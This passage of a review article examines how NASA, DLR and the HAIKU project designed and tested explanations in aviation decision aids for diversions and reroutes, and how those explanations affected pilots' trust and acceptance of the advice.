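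Pilots may also have looked up other airports without doubting the planner's choice. The percentage is the chance of landing on the first attempt, so a pilot who sends an aircraft to an airport with a 50% chance has to consider where it will go if the approach fails. Looking up another airport would then be ordinary contingency planning, though the logs would still record it as exploration.

How often pilots explore alternatives is a poor proxy for trust. Dao and colleagues inferred a fair degree of trust in the older planner partly from how few alternatives pilots examined. In this simulation, the same pilots using the same display explored twice as often when even the best option was poor. Judged on the high-risk aircraft alone, they would have seemed much more distrustful.

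This also suggests why the added reasons barely changed how much pilots explored. Those reasons described the route, approach and landing at the recommended airport. A pilot who read that the crosswind there was strong knew why the estimate was low, but still didn't know whether the crosswind was weaker forty miles away. A line such as "next best: Westbury, 42%, wet runway" would have addressed that question directly. None of the three displays included such a comparison automatically, so the simulation can't show whether it would have saved pilots the search.

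The reasons don't seem to have made the planner's method clear either. In the interview afterwards, one pilot suggested that the planner use a decision model that was effectively the one it was already using.

### Did explanation make pilots accept more advice?

According to the abstract of the paper by Sadler and colleagues, acceptance rose with transparency, and the conclusion states that transparency played a significant role in agreement with the planner. However, the results section reports no statistically significant effect of transparency on acceptance (p > 0.10), so the experiment did not establish the finding stated in the abstract.

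The risk level did make a significant difference (p = 0.046), although the paper contradicts itself about the direction. The results section has acceptance rising with risk, and the discussion has it falling. The figures support the discussion: acceptance ranged from 79% to 95% for low-risk aircraft and from 73% to 86% for high-risk ones. With advice only, it seems to have been 79% for both. (The paper prints 21%, which must be the rejection rate, since it gives 73% as the lowest acceptance rate anywhere.)

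The lack of a significant effect of transparency does not mean that explanation had no effect, because pilots accepted most of the advice whatever the display. A pilot who already takes every recommendation can't take more of them when the planner gives reasons. The next table shows how many of the 12 pilots had reached this ceiling:

| Pilots who accepted every recommendation | Advice only | Number | Number and reasons |
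|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| High-risk aircraft | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Five pilots already accepted every recommendation for low-risk aircraft with advice only, so only seven could show a benefit. Each of them handled only six low-risk aircraft per display, so one changed decision moved a pilot's rate by 17 percentage points. Pilots who accepted everything with all three displays also added no information to the Friedman test, because their three results tied. A real improvement could therefore easily fail to reach significance. If an explanation did raise acceptance for low-risk aircraft from 79% to 95%, pilots would reject one good recommendation in 20 instead of about one in five, a difference an airline would notice.

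Explanation may also have had opposite effects on the two kinds of aircraft. Six pilots accepted every high-risk recommendation when they had the number, but only two did when they also had the reasons. Reasons could plausibly reduce acceptance here, because a reason for a poor rating is also a reason not to land at that airport. If reasons encouraged pilots to take good options and discouraged them from taking poor ones, an analysis that pooled all the aircraft could miss both effects. But the drop from six pilots to two is weak evidence, because even if four pilots became more selective and none became less so, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in eight.

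Pilots usually accepted the planner's recommendation even after exploring other options. They explored alternatives for more than three-quarters of the high-risk aircraft when they had an explanation, but rejected at most 27% of the recommendations. So they must have accepted the planner's choice in roughly two-thirds or more of the cases where they explored alternatives.

The rejections were not necessarily mistakes. By the planner's calculation, every alternative was riskier, which would make each rejection a case of underuse. But when the researchers asked what matters in a real emergency, pilots put distance near the top, along with whether the airport has services and facilities for their airline. The paper does not list airline facilities among the main factors in the planner's risk calculation. A pilot who accepted slightly more risk in exchange for a maintenance base may have made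 a good decision, and the simulation had no independent standard for telling good decisions from bad.

### A ground station that compared the options

Before the simulation began, two experts who tried out the scenarios asked for a way to weight some of the planner's factors more heavily than others. Battiste and colleagues describe a similar problem in a separate ground-station trial with five dispatchers and five airline pilots. One participant liked being able to check the planner's advice against the weather broadcast. Another had a risk rating but was not always sure whether the planner prioritized weather, distance or time, and so relied on personal judgement.

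NASA then gave the ground station features meant to make the planner work more like a teammate, an approach it calls human-autonomy teaming. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues tested these features with four dispatchers and two airline pilots in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*. After three and a half hours of training, each operator worked through one 50-minute scenario with the new features and one without. Each scenario had up to 30 aircraft according to the paper, or about 40 according to conference slides of the same title by Brandt, Russell and colleagues. Most flights needed only monitoring, but around six per scenario ran into trouble, such as a lavatory fire, an open cargo door or a sick passenger.

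The operator first entered the type of problem, which pilots had asked to be able to do in the experiment by Ho and colleagues. For a sick passenger, the operator selected "Medical Emergency". The planner then gave extra weight to arrival time and to each airport's distance from a hospital, and displayed its weights on a row of sliders. A table below the sliders compared the recommended airports by risk, fuel, arrival time, distance, services and medical facilities. In one example, the planner ranked Cheyenne first because its trauma centre was three miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre was further from the runway. An operator who cared more about landing quickly could move the sliders and request a new ranking.

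This explanation differs in kind from the one in the 2016 simulation. The table shows the operator what Cheyenne has that Denver lacks, and the sliders show which of the planner's priorities determined the choice. Where possible, the table gives quantities such as miles instead of internal scores. It uses words for other output because, according to the slides, pilots had found the planner's numbers misleading.

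It is less clear what the comparison condition lacked. Brandt and colleagues write that a window with the weather and the planner's reasoning appeared both with and without the new features. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, which analyses the operators' behaviour in the same study, Strybel, Keeler and colleagues show only the weather in the version without those features. The operators may therefore have been comparing a table against a list of reasons, or a version with both against a version with neither. The new version also had an electronic checklist, which further complicates the comparison.

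| | With teaming features | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that their own diversions were appropriate (1 to 9) | 7.8 | 6.3 | 0.01 |
| Found the planner's recommendations acceptable (1 to 9) | 6.7 | 5.3 | 0.12 |
| Would rely on the planner without hesitation (1 to 9) | 5.7 | 5.2 | 0.41 |
| Time per change of flight plan | 101 seconds | 64 seconds | 0.03 |
| Time looking at the planner | 54 seconds | 28 seconds | 0.01 |
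| Time looking at instruments, charts and the national map | 10 seconds | 16 seconds | 0.06 |

All six operators preferred the version with the new features and became more confident in their own decisions, but their willingness to rely on the planner barely changed. A good comparison of options may help operators decide, while they credit the planner for only part of that help. However, their greater confidence doesn't show that their decisions were more accurate, and six people are too few to rule out a real gain in reliance. Battiste and colleagues report a similar pattern from a later trial in which 12 airline pilots used the tools on a tablet in the cockpit. The pilots clearly preferred having the features, but their ratings of trust, workload and awareness of the situation did not differ.

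Operators took 37 seconds longer on each flight plan change when they had the new features. They spent some of that time moving the sliders. Even when they left the sliders alone, they looked at the planner for 42 seconds, compared with 28 seconds without the features, though this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08). They still reported a lower workload, so the extra reading does not seem to have burdened them.

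Time spent on the other displays, which Strybel and colleagues treat as a possible sign of verification, fell by about a third. But unlike a bare percentage, the table contained much of the data that operators might otherwise have looked up, so they may have been checking just as carefully in one place instead of several. Strybel and colleagues ask whether the extra time led to better diversions, but they had no measure of diversion quality. Shively (2017), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, a summary of the work for a NATO group, therefore refers to potential advantages and disadvantages.

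The operators were sure they wanted reasons. One said of the table that no dispatcher "would just be comfortable with making a decision without knowing why." They were still reluctant to let the planner make diversion decisions for them, and one thought it needed more work before anyone could trust it.

The operators' use of the sliders shows more specifically where they disagreed with the planner. In the medical emergency, only one of the six operators changed the planner's weights, but in the lavatory fire, five changed the weight on distance. The sliders let operators see how heavily the planner weighted distance, which they could not have learned from a list of reasons for choosing an airport. The changes also showed the designers that this was the setting to fix, which a log of accepted and rejected airports would not have done.

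## A cockpit adviser with a summary first and detail on request

The comparison table in NASA's ground station kept most of the planner's data in view. The German Aerospace Center (DLR)'s Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS) instead shows the crew a rating for each airport and lets them open the figures behind it with one touch. DLR began work on IPAS in 2021 to study artificial intelligence in airliner cockpits. It is still a demonstrator, according to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), so the evidence about it comes from simulators and interviews.

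### From one rating to a page of values

*Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit* (Djartov and Würfel, 2025) describes IPAS, a system that mainly helps crews choose an airport in a mid-flight emergency. When the aircraft develops a fault, IPAS shows how the fault affects the flight and what an alternate airport must therefore offer, then lists airports.

*User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) describes this list. Each airport has an overall rating and six coloured icons for what DLR calls factor groups: distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility and airport operations. The crew can touch an airport to open a page showing every factor in the six groups, with its value and a colour for how the system rates it.

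On the invented flight to Easton, Norwood might have a green rating and six green icons. Westbury might have an amber rating, with a red icon for wind and an amber one for the runway. The captain can see at once that Westbury's main problem is the wind, and can touch the airport to see details of the 24-knot crosswind and the wet runway.

The overall rating is a brief summary, and the page of values is most of a detailed justification. The icons fall between them because they show the kind of problem but not its size. The page of values shows the system's data on Westbury and its rating of each item, but not how heavily the short distance was weighed against the strong crosswind in the final amber rating.

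### Explanations that pilots put together themselves

DLR's researchers first asked pilots what help they needed. Würfel, Djartov and colleagues report in *Intelligent Pilot Advisory System* that crews most wanted help under high workload, for instance when a technical failure forces them to choose another airport at short notice. Crews would have to understand the options quickly, and the researchers considered two ways to make this possible. One was explainable AI, which tries to show users how the system computed its answer. The other was an interface designed around the pilot's own field, with content that pilots already know how to interpret.

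They leaned towards the second, which Würfel, Papenfuß and Wies (2024) developed into a concept in *Operationalizing AI explainability using interpretability cues in the cockpit*. The interface gives pilots pieces of information from the system's calculations. Pilots combine these with what they already know to explain the result to themselves, without having to follow the algorithm.

In the experiment by Ho and colleagues, NASA's planner told pilots in a sentence that the crosswind was too high for a safe landing. IPAS would show only "24 knots" in red. The captain knows the aircraft's crosswind limit, any lower limit the airline sets, and how a wet runway affects both, and so can work out why Westbury rates badly. The captain can also disagree more easily when given the crosswind speed than when given only the conclusion.

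The risk is that pilots form an explanation that differs from the system's. *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS* (Würfel and Flemisch, 2024) describes two cases. In one, seven airline pilots tested the demonstrator in five simulated emergencies. The display used green and red arrows to show whether the AI treated a factor as important or less important, but some pilots read the arrows as a forecast. A captain who thinks a red arrow means the wind is getting worse might rule out an airport where the wind is steady.

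In the other case, some pilots took a value shown in red to be out of limits, while others thought the AI had only rated it as bad. Crews can accept a bad value, but they can't normally plan a landing outside limits, so two pilots could draw opposite conclusions about an airport from the same red value.

Otherwise, the seven pilots generally felt they could understand what the AI showed them. They agreed that it helped them choose an airport, because it gave them more options and brought in factors they might not have considered. But they had no other version to compare it with, and Würfel and Flemisch wrote that the concept still needed an experimental test. One aim of *Operational explainability of AI* (Würfel, 2026) is to validate the concept.

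### A test with nineteen pilots

Ternus's 2024 study did have a comparison group, although it concerned routine flights. She extended IPAS to routine use partly because emergencies are rare, so pilots who saw the system only in an emergency would have had little chance to learn how good its advice was.

Her version monitors the route and places messages along a timeline of the flight. A message can be information, a notification of something that might have a minor effect, or a warning that the crew may have to divert. Each message comes with advice, and a warning offers several courses of action with the recommended one marked. The main page also shows the destination's overall rating and icons, and another page lists the nearest alternate airports with their ratings and icons.

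Nineteen pilots took part. Ternus excluded one after an interface error disrupted his session, leaving the 18 reported in her abstract, nine in each group. All 18 were men, all but one were German, and 13 were first officers. They averaged about 4,400 flying hours. The simulator reproduced an Airbus cockpit (an A320 according to the abstract, an A321 according to the methods chapter) on flat touchscreens.

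The summary and detail groups both saw the messages, advice, ratings and icons, but only the detail group could open pages with more information. Touching an airport's rating showed its factors and values. Touching a message showed the reasons for the message and the advice, the source of the data, and a scale of the system's confidence. The study therefore tested the effect of adding detail on request to a brief summary more directly than either of the earlier NASA experiments.

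Each pilot flew two sessions in the same order. The first was the end of a flight from Dublin to Munich. With 225 nautical miles to go, the crosswind at Munich rose above the airline's limit and IPAS recommended a diversion. The second was the early part of a flight from Madrid to Munich. Snow closed one runway at Munich, and with 695 nautical miles to go the system warned that both runways would probably be closed on arrival. At 450 knots, the pilots had about half an hour before reaching Munich in the first session and an hour and a half in the second.

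Ternus wrote the system's output by hand, without AI, with the help of two pilots and an aerospace engineer. She does not report including any deliberately wrong advice. She asked the pilots in the study to think aloud as they flew, gave them questionnaires after each session and interviewed them at the end.

The study measured trust but not acceptance. After the crosswind warning, most pilots said they would prepare for a possible diversion and monitor the wind, while three decided to divert immediately. After the snow warning, all of them kept going and started preparing. Ternus does not break these decisions down by group, so it is unclear whether the detail made pilots more likely to take the advice.

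### What the extra detail changed

Trust hardly differed between the groups. The table gives average scores on an established scale of trust in computers, a European index of trust in air traffic systems, a questionnaire Ternus based on the European regulator's principles, and two separate statements.

| Average score | Detail, session 1 | Summary, session 1 | Detail, session 2 | Summary, session 2 |
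|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in computers (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 3.24 | 3.43 | 3.26 |
| Trust in air traffic systems (0 to 6) | 4.50 | 4.04 | 4.67 | 4.37 |
| Regulator's principles (1 to 5) | 3.30 | 3.48 | 3.48 | 3.46 |
| "I trust the system" (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| "I have enough information to trust the system adequately" (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 2.67 | 3.78 | 2.67 |

The only statistically significant difference is in the last row, in the second session (Mann-Whitney U = 61.5, p < 0.05). The test ranks all 18 answers and checks whether one group's answers tend to be higher. After the first session, five of the nine pilots with detail agreed that they had enough information, compared with three of the nine without it. After the second session, eight pilots with detail agreed, compared with three without it.

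The other rows show no significant difference, but this is only weak evidence that detail has no effect on trust. The groups were so small and the answers so spread out that the study would probably have missed any difference of less than about 1.4 points on the index of trust in air traffic systems. A single answer could also shift an average noticeably. One pilot in the detail group twice strongly disagreed that he trusted the system, although in the second session he gave it full marks for reliability and accuracy. He may have misread the scale. Without him, the detail group's average for "I trust the system" in the first session would rise from 3.33 to 3.63, slightly above the summary group's.

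The one significant difference could be due to chance. Both groups responded to more than 40 statements about trust in each session, and with that many comparisons a couple would be expected to fall below p = 0.05 even if the detail made no difference. The order of the sessions is another problem, because the pilots had a different scenario and more practice in the second session.

But the individual answers suggest that the difference is real. Three pilots in the detail group moved from disagreeing to agreeing that they had enough information. Two of them had forgotten in the first session that they could open the page behind a message, and used it in the second only after a reminder. Those two changed their minds after they began reading the detail, as one would expect if the detail was responsible.

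In the second session, six of the nine people in the summary group said they trusted the system adequately, including three who said they did not have enough information to do so. These three were presumably relying on something else, perhaps DLR's reputation or the fact that nothing had gone wrong so far.

*Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026), a poster on two versions of IPAS that differ in transparency, concludes that more transparency doesn't necessarily raise trust but helps pilots assess whether their trust is appropriate. The abstract mentions no new participants, so the poster may draw on the same 18 pilots. Its conclusion goes a little beyond their answers, because the pilots who got detailed explanations felt better able to judge the system, but the 2024 study did not test whether they judged it better.

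### Why pilots wanted the detail

The best evidence that crews want more than a summary comes from the summary group. Most of its pilots touched the airport rating to get more information, although nobody had told them they could and touching it did nothing in their version. Some of this may have been habit, since people tend to tap anything that looks like a button, but the pilots also said what information they were missing.

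Most pilots who had the detail still wanted more explanation. When Ternus asked all 18 pilots whether they would like more or less, 14 wanted more, seven in each group. Only one pilot, in the detail group, wanted less.

**Checking the source and age of the data.** While flying, four pilots in the summary group asked for an original data source, and one wanted to know where the system got its weather data. In the interviews, everyone in the detail group said they valued the line that named the source, and seven pilots wanted a link to the original. Pilots also asked for a timestamp on each message, especially for weather. The screen already showed when the system had last updated its database, but a database updated at 17:40 can still contain a weather report from 17:20.

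Pilots who skipped weather checks in NASA's simulation may therefore still have wanted the data.

**Finding the information behind a rating.** When pilots in the summary group touched the rating, they were looking for information about the airport. All nine pilots in the detail group found the airport page helpful. Most pilots also wanted to be able to request an explanation of how much weight each factor carried. One thought this would help him see whether an important factor had been overlooked, and described IPAS as a third opinion that the crew could use to check its own. The misread arrows in the earlier demonstrator were meant to show this weighting, so pilots wanted the information but needed it shown more clearly.

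The pilots also wanted facts that the rating left out. When asked what they would need to know in a diversion, seven mentioned operational matters such as onward transport for passengers. Six wanted to know how much room the surrounding airports had and where other aircraft were heading. If Munich closes, every flight bound for it needs somewhere else to land, so an airport with good weather may have no parking left. Three wanted to know how much fuel they would have on arrival and how many approaches they could fly before they had to go elsewhere.

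**Comparing options.** All 18 pilots wanted to sort or change the list of alternate airports by their own criteria, and 16 wanted an overview of every possible alternate along the route. One suggestion from the interviews was to let pilots choose two airports and see their data side by side. This is good evidence that pilots want to compare airports, but not that they opened the detail pages to do it. Comparing airports is hard when each page covers only one, because the pilot has to remember one airport's figures while reading another's.

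Two other plausible reasons have less support. One is that a pilot might open the detail to brief the colleague in the other seat. Würfel and Flemisch mention that when two pilots used IPAS as a crew, they seemed to make joint decisions better. The researchers had not expected this and planned to study it. Some of Ternus's pilots disliked the idea of filtering out messages because a colleague sharing the display would lose them too. Neither observation shows a pilot opening a page to brief someone.

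Pilots might also use the detail to learn how the system behaves. Eight of the nine in the detail group said afterwards that the explanations had helped them understand it, but they may have looked for other reasons. Four pilots expected trust to depend particularly on experience. One thought three good experiences would make a pilot think very well of the system, but added, "If you have a bad one twice, you question it all the more."

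Pilots were more favourable to explanation in the interviews than in the questionnaires. One said he did not trust the system at first but came to trust it more as he got more information. The summary group, shown the missing pages at the end, also expected them to increase trust. These answers deserve less weight than what pilots did or asked for unprompted. The pilots were talking to the people who had built the pages, and pilots can easily say that more information would help when they are not flying.

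More detail can also leave a pilot dissatisfied. One pilot in the detail group said the detail had increased his trust, but not as much as he wanted. He wanted the raw data, and after the second session he strongly disagreed that he had enough information. He was also the only pilot in his group who did not want to use the system regularly.

### The effort of reading it

In early interviews that Würfel and Flemisch describe, held before DLR had built anything, some pilots feared the opposite problem: that they would struggle to understand the AI's results, or that interpreting them would take too much mental effort. Two of Ternus's pilots similarly complained that her messages contained so much text that reading them demanded a lot of attention. Others found the amount acceptable and even necessary.

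The pilots liked the simple main page and the option to see more detail, but they could use that option only if they remembered it. In a rehearsal before the study, one participant did not realise that the messages could be opened, so Ternus added a line of text explaining this. Several pilots in the detail group still forgot, and used the detail page only when someone reminded them. Pilots who used the system every day would probably remember the page, but those who used it only when something had gone wrong might not.

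Her study doesn't show whether reading the detail would take too much effort in an emergency, because the aircraft was in cruise with nothing broken and the pilots had at least half an hour before they reached Munich. The seven pilots in the earlier test did face emergencies and generally understood the display, but Würfel and Flemisch do not report how long they took or how much of the detail they opened. So the pilots who wanted more detail may be right about calm flights, even if the others are right that it would take too much effort in an emergency.

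Pilots also might not open the detail at the right moments, which experiments with adjustable transparency have tested more directly. A busy captain who sees a green rating has no reason to touch it, even if it is based on an old weather report. DLR could give the captain a reason to look by moving the time of the report, the most useful item on the detail page, into the summary beside the rating. This would add five characters.

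### What the European regulator asks for

DLR's researchers took the idea of "operational explainability" from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the European Union. According to Würfel and Flemisch's summary of EASA's 2023 AI roadmap, the system should give its end user understandable information about how the AI reached its results, suited to that person's needs, expertise, tasks and goals. EASA treats this separately from the explanations engineers need while developing the system and gathering evidence that it has learned properly. For example, an engineer might want to know which training examples shaped the rating for Westbury, while the captain wants to know about the crosswind.

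How much explanation EASA expects depends on what the AI does. Ternus reports that EASA considers its existing cockpit rules sufficient for its lowest level, 1A, which covers systems that help people gather and analyse information. EASA expects more explanation from level 1B upwards. Level 1B covers systems that suggest decisions for a human to validate and carry out. IPAS seems to belong there, since it recommends an airport and leaves the choice to the crew.

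In 2024 EASA published more specific objectives for levels 1 and 2. Ternus designed her pages around a selection of them, so her study also gives some idea of how they work in practice:

| EASA's 2024 objective | Feature in Ternus's design | How pilots responded |
|---|---|---|
| The user can assess from the explanation whether the advice is appropriate | Data source, factors and values | Valued them, and wanted times and links to sources |
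| The level of abstraction suits the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the general trust in the system | A rating, then icons, then values | Liked the simple main page, but 14 of 18 wanted more explanation |
| The user can get an explanation, or more detail on one, upon request | Pages behind messages and ratings | Found them helpful, but several forgot the message page |
| The system indicates its confidence, based on measurements or quantified uncertainty | A confidence scale | Were unsure what they would gain from it |

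The objective in the top row is most relevant to overreliance because meeting it requires an explanation the operator can use to check the advice.

EASA does not fix how detailed an explanation must be, but it expects the manufacturer to justify the level of detail it chooses for the task and the user. This would allow a rating alone during a cargo fire and a full page in cruise. None of the objectives that Ternus lists covers when an explanation should appear. The objective on requests leaves the timing partly to pilots, who can ask for an explanation when they need one, but a manufacturer could meet its wording with a page that some of the crew have forgotten exists.

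The pilots' doubts about the confidence scale are weak evidence against the objective. The scale in the prototype was a fixed picture, not based on any measurement. Several pilots said they would need experience with the system to know how much to trust such a figure, and they could not get that experience from two short flights with made-up confidence levels.

These objectives are guidance from an EASA concept paper and set out what an applicant for approval "should" do. There may also be a more formal requirement. AviRail Consulting's *KI in der Luftfahrt* (2025), a set of conference slides from November of that year, lists an EASA provision called "DS.AI 170: Operational Explainability" under the regulatory framework for aviation. According to the slides, the AI must present the "why" in suitable depth. This is a consultant's paraphrase, and it doesn't establish the provision's exact wording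 or whether it is a proposal or already binds manufacturers. Like the 2024 guidance, the paraphrase leaves the depth to the circumstances.

The details were probably still open in mid-2026. That June, DLR wrote that the findings of its project, whose partners included EASA, would feed into the European debate on introducing such systems safely. DLR's recommendations focused on telling operators what the AI can and cannot do, training them, and introducing new functions gradually. They put less weight on explaining individual pieces of advice than the IPAS studies might suggest.

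## Rerouting advice: the reason, the change and its cost

IPAS and NASA's planners mainly help crews choose an airport. A reroute usually keeps the destination and changes only the path, for example to avoid a storm or cut out a detour that is no longer needed. Before they agree, pilots and dispatchers need to know why the current route should change, what the new route is, and how it will affect time, fuel, comfort and passengers' connections.

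The change, the reason and the cost roughly match levels 1, 2 and 3 of the SAT model. But the reason given is often incomplete. "Storms ahead" explains why the flight should leave its old route, but a full justification also has to explain why the software chose to pass the storms on one side rather than the other.

### A reroute message in two lengths

Take the flight to Easton on another day, again with invented places and figures. At 16:52 the aircraft is flying at 450 knots towards a waypoint called LARCH, 150 nautical miles ahead, and there are thunderstorms near it. A decision aid recommends a way round, and its designer can show each part of the message in a short or a long form:

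| | Short form | Long form |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Storms near LARCH. | Line of thunderstorms across the route at LARCH, moving east at 25 knots. Radar image of 16:50. The gap on your route will be about 12 miles wide when you reach it at 17:12. |
| Change | Turn at BIRCH, fly via CEDAR, rejoin at MAPLE. | Leave the route at BIRCH at 17:00, direct to CEDAR, direct to MAPLE, then as planned. Stay at 36,000 feet. Passes 35 miles north of the storms. Going south would add another 20 miles. |
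| Cost | 6 minutes longer. | 45 miles, 6 minutes and 250 kg of fuel more than the planned route. Landing at 18:06 with 2,900 kg. Two passengers will miss a connection. |

The short form gives the reason, the change and its cost, and the crew can read it in a few seconds. The long form lets them check the advice, because they can compare the radar image with their own display and see that the software evaluated a route to the south.

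"6 minutes longer" can still mislead, because it compares the new route with a planned route that the crew may not be willing to fly. If they are unwilling to fly through a 12-mile gap between thunderstorms, their real alternative is to carry on and find a way round later. If that would add 11 minutes to the planned route, the reroute saves them 5 minutes. The software should show which route it is using for comparison, especially when the crew are likely to reject that route anyway.

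### Which part to expand

A designer can expand the reason, the change and the cost separately, because the crew may need a lot of detail about one and hardly any about the others.

The reason needs the most detail when the crew cannot see the hazard. If the storms near LARCH are bright red on the aircraft's own radar, two words are enough. But weather radar does not show turbulence in clear air, heavy rain can hide a second storm behind the first, and closed airspace looks the same as open airspace. In these cases the crew depend on the sender's information, so the message should identify the source and its age. A captain can assess "Severe turbulence reported by two aircraft at 36,000 feet, 16:44" more easily than "turbulence ahead".

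When the new route is complicated, the crew need more detail about the change because they have to enter the route in the flight computer, check the entry and see where the route takes them. If the route has five new waypoints and a change of altitude, they need a drawing that shows the old and new paths together, even if the reason is as simple as "storms".

The cost needs the most detail when the benefit is purely economic. Suppose the storms near LARCH have cleared, and a flight that was due to go around them could now fly straight from BIRCH to MAPLE. The longer route is still fine, so the only reason to change it is the saving. "Saves 6 minutes" leaves out details a dispatcher would want, such as how long the offer lasts and whether aircraft are already waiting to land at Easton. If they are, the flight may spend the saved time waiting too.

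These recommendations are mostly inference. None of the studies described here varied the reason, the change and the cost separately, so they can't show which part most affects acceptance. Some details have better support. Pilots in Ternus's study asked for the source and time of weather data. In an airline trial of NASA's rerouting software, staff missed savings because they took too long to act, and one of them could not send the dispatcher a picture of a route in time. These problems support showing when an offer expires and drawing the new route, but the trial did not compare different messages.

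### HAIKU: pilots choose what matters

The drawbacks of a new route are also hard to express because people care about different ones. A smoother route may burn more fuel, and a cheaper one may make passengers miss their connections. In HAIKU, a European research project, pilots told a rerouting assistant what they cared about most before it proposed anything.

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes using the assistant COMBI to find another airport when the weather closes the planned one. A crew can take 12 to 15 minutes to find a suitable airport, while COMBI finds up to three in less than a minute. This comparison slightly overstates the time saved, because the crew still have to read COMBI's proposals and choose one, and they may take more time to query the selection.

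In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues tested an early version with six airline pilots, who averaged about 9,000 flying hours. The pilots picked a point on a triangle to rank three goals: passenger comfort, airline profitability and "pilot cognitive comfort", which meant sparing the crew mental effort. For example, a point near passenger comfort, on the side towards profitability, meant that passenger comfort came first and profitability second.

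Pilots could not trade safety for any of these goals. Every route had to allow a safe landing and meet the legal fuel minimum, and the screen showed safety as a grey bar fixed at 100%. The fixed bar makes the rule clear, but it can't help a crew notice that one route passes closer to a storm than another.

The mock-up drew each route on a map with the weather, the estimated time and fuel at the destination, and a score for each goal. Pilots could ask for more detail on how a route contributed to the goals. The researchers compared three kinds of assistance:

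| Kind of assistance | What the pilot received |
|---|---|
| Decision support | Three routes, all chosen to do as well as possible on the pilot's first goal |
| Cooperative | One such route when the threat was minor, otherwise the same as decision support |
| Collaborative | Two routes: one shared any loss evenly between the other two goals, and one weighed that loss against the gain on the first goal |

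The pilots talked through a flight from Marseille to Munich in four kinds of weather. They rated every kind of assistance above 5 out of 10 for usefulness compared with being alone in the cockpit. Decision support tended to score highest, followed by collaborative and then cooperative assistance. In interviews, they said they liked having several options.

Hentati and colleagues had expected cooperative assistance to produce better decisions than decision support. The pilots preferred decision support, but their usefulness ratings don't measure decision quality. With six pilots, the researchers looked only for trends and did not test any of the differences for significance.

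Pilots decided quickly with cooperative assistance, often because they had fewer options. Hentati and colleagues suggest that some may have accepted the single route even when it was not the best one for them. If so, offering one option could raise acceptance without making the route more convincing. The pilots took longer when they had two or three routes to compare. They had plenty of time, but the same choice could be a burden with a storm ten minutes away.

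The three kinds of assistance differed in both how many routes they offered and how the software chose them, so the pilots' preferences can't be attributed to either feature alone. The researchers also did not compare a general explanation with a specific one. When asked how best to provide additional information, the pilots recommended trying several versions in prototypes first. Trust did not change. It averaged 2.75 out of 5 on a questionnaire about AI and technology in general, which would probably not detect a pilot's doubts about one route.

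In the interviews, pilots understood passenger comfort and airline profitability but found pilot cognitive comfort harder to assess. Hentati and colleagues recommend training pilots in the model behind each goal. A designer could also show the quantity behind the score, such as "10 minutes of light turbulence instead of 25" rather than "comfort 8 out of 10". A captain can compare those times with the latest reports and decide whether the smoother ride is worth the fuel, which is hard to do with a score alone.

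### Explanation levels and HAIKU's missing comparison

HAIKU had a scheme for moving from general to specific explanations. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, adapted it from work on military information systems. The original has six levels. The reader needs about 10 seconds to take in the main claim, about 30 seconds for the main reason and about five minutes for the justification. The last level, with all the data and the alternatives considered, takes more than an hour.

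Because tower controllers don't have an hour to study an explanation, Venditti and colleagues cut the scheme to four levels for an aid that recommends the order of landings and take-offs at Alicante. An overview of the traffic should take less than 5 seconds to read, a change in the order with its main reason less than 10, and the data behind the change less than a minute. The last level is a log for controllers to study afterwards. The team tried several explanations of an aircraft's place in the order and chose the simplest, the time the aircraft should use the runway.

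In the Easton example, the short message would fit the 10-second level and the long message would fit the one-minute level. These times are design targets, and Venditti and colleagues do not report timing anyone. In early sessions, controllers wanted brief explanations at peak periods and details when traffic was calmer, which supports offering details on request. But the sessions did not test whether brief or detailed explanations led controllers to accept more advice, or better advice.

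HAIKU planned simulations to explore how pilots and software should divide the work, followed by a more realistic, high-fidelity trial of the final rerouting assistant concept, according to *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2024). The project finished in August 2025, according to *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, its entry in TRIMIS, a European Commission database of transport research. The Commission's CORDIS page of the same title lists a second validation report among the deliverables but gives no results. Because the six pilots rated a mock-up, their ratings show what they liked in it but can't show which explanation would have made them take a route in flight.

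### Shortcuts for American Airlines

Staff at American Airlines' operations centre in Fort Worth used NASA's Dynamic Weather Routes with live traffic from July to October 2012, and some of the airline's aircraft flew the resulting routes.

In *Operational Evaluation of Dynamic Weather Routes at American Airlines*, McNally, Sheth and colleagues (2013) explain why shortcuts become available. Dispatchers must file a flight plan at least 45 minutes before the aircraft leaves the gate, using the best forecast they have. The storms then move, and busy staff may not notice that a flight no longer needs its detour. The Dynamic Weather Routes software searched for flights with large course changes and looked for a quicker way around the weather. It normally alerted staff when it found a possible saving of at least five minutes. The advice was mostly economic because the flights already had routes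 that avoided the weather.

A chime sounded when a new flight appeared on the list. An air traffic control coordinator at the airline could click on the flight to see the proposed route drawn over the weather, along with the flying time saved, possible conflicts with other traffic, restricted airspace, and any congestion in the sectors ahead (blocks of airspace each handled by one controller or a small team). The coordinator could move the waypoints and see how the figures changed.

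The software also e-mailed alerts to people away from the desk. One read "DWR Alert: 11.7 min AAL1779/MD83 KDFW/KPDX JNC/1". A reader who knew the codes learned that an American Airlines flight from Dallas to Portland could save 11.7 minutes by flying to Grand Junction via one extra waypoint. The alert gave the route change and the time saved, but not the reason for the change. That was probably enough to get someone to look at the display, where they could see the weather.

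The staff's responses over three months were as follows:

| | Flights |
|---|---|
| Software proposed a route | 637 |
| Staff evaluated the route | 156 |
| Staff rated it acceptable, as proposed or with changes | 71 |
| Staff looked at it but cancelled without a verdict | 67 |
| Controllers rerouted the flight as a result | 11 |

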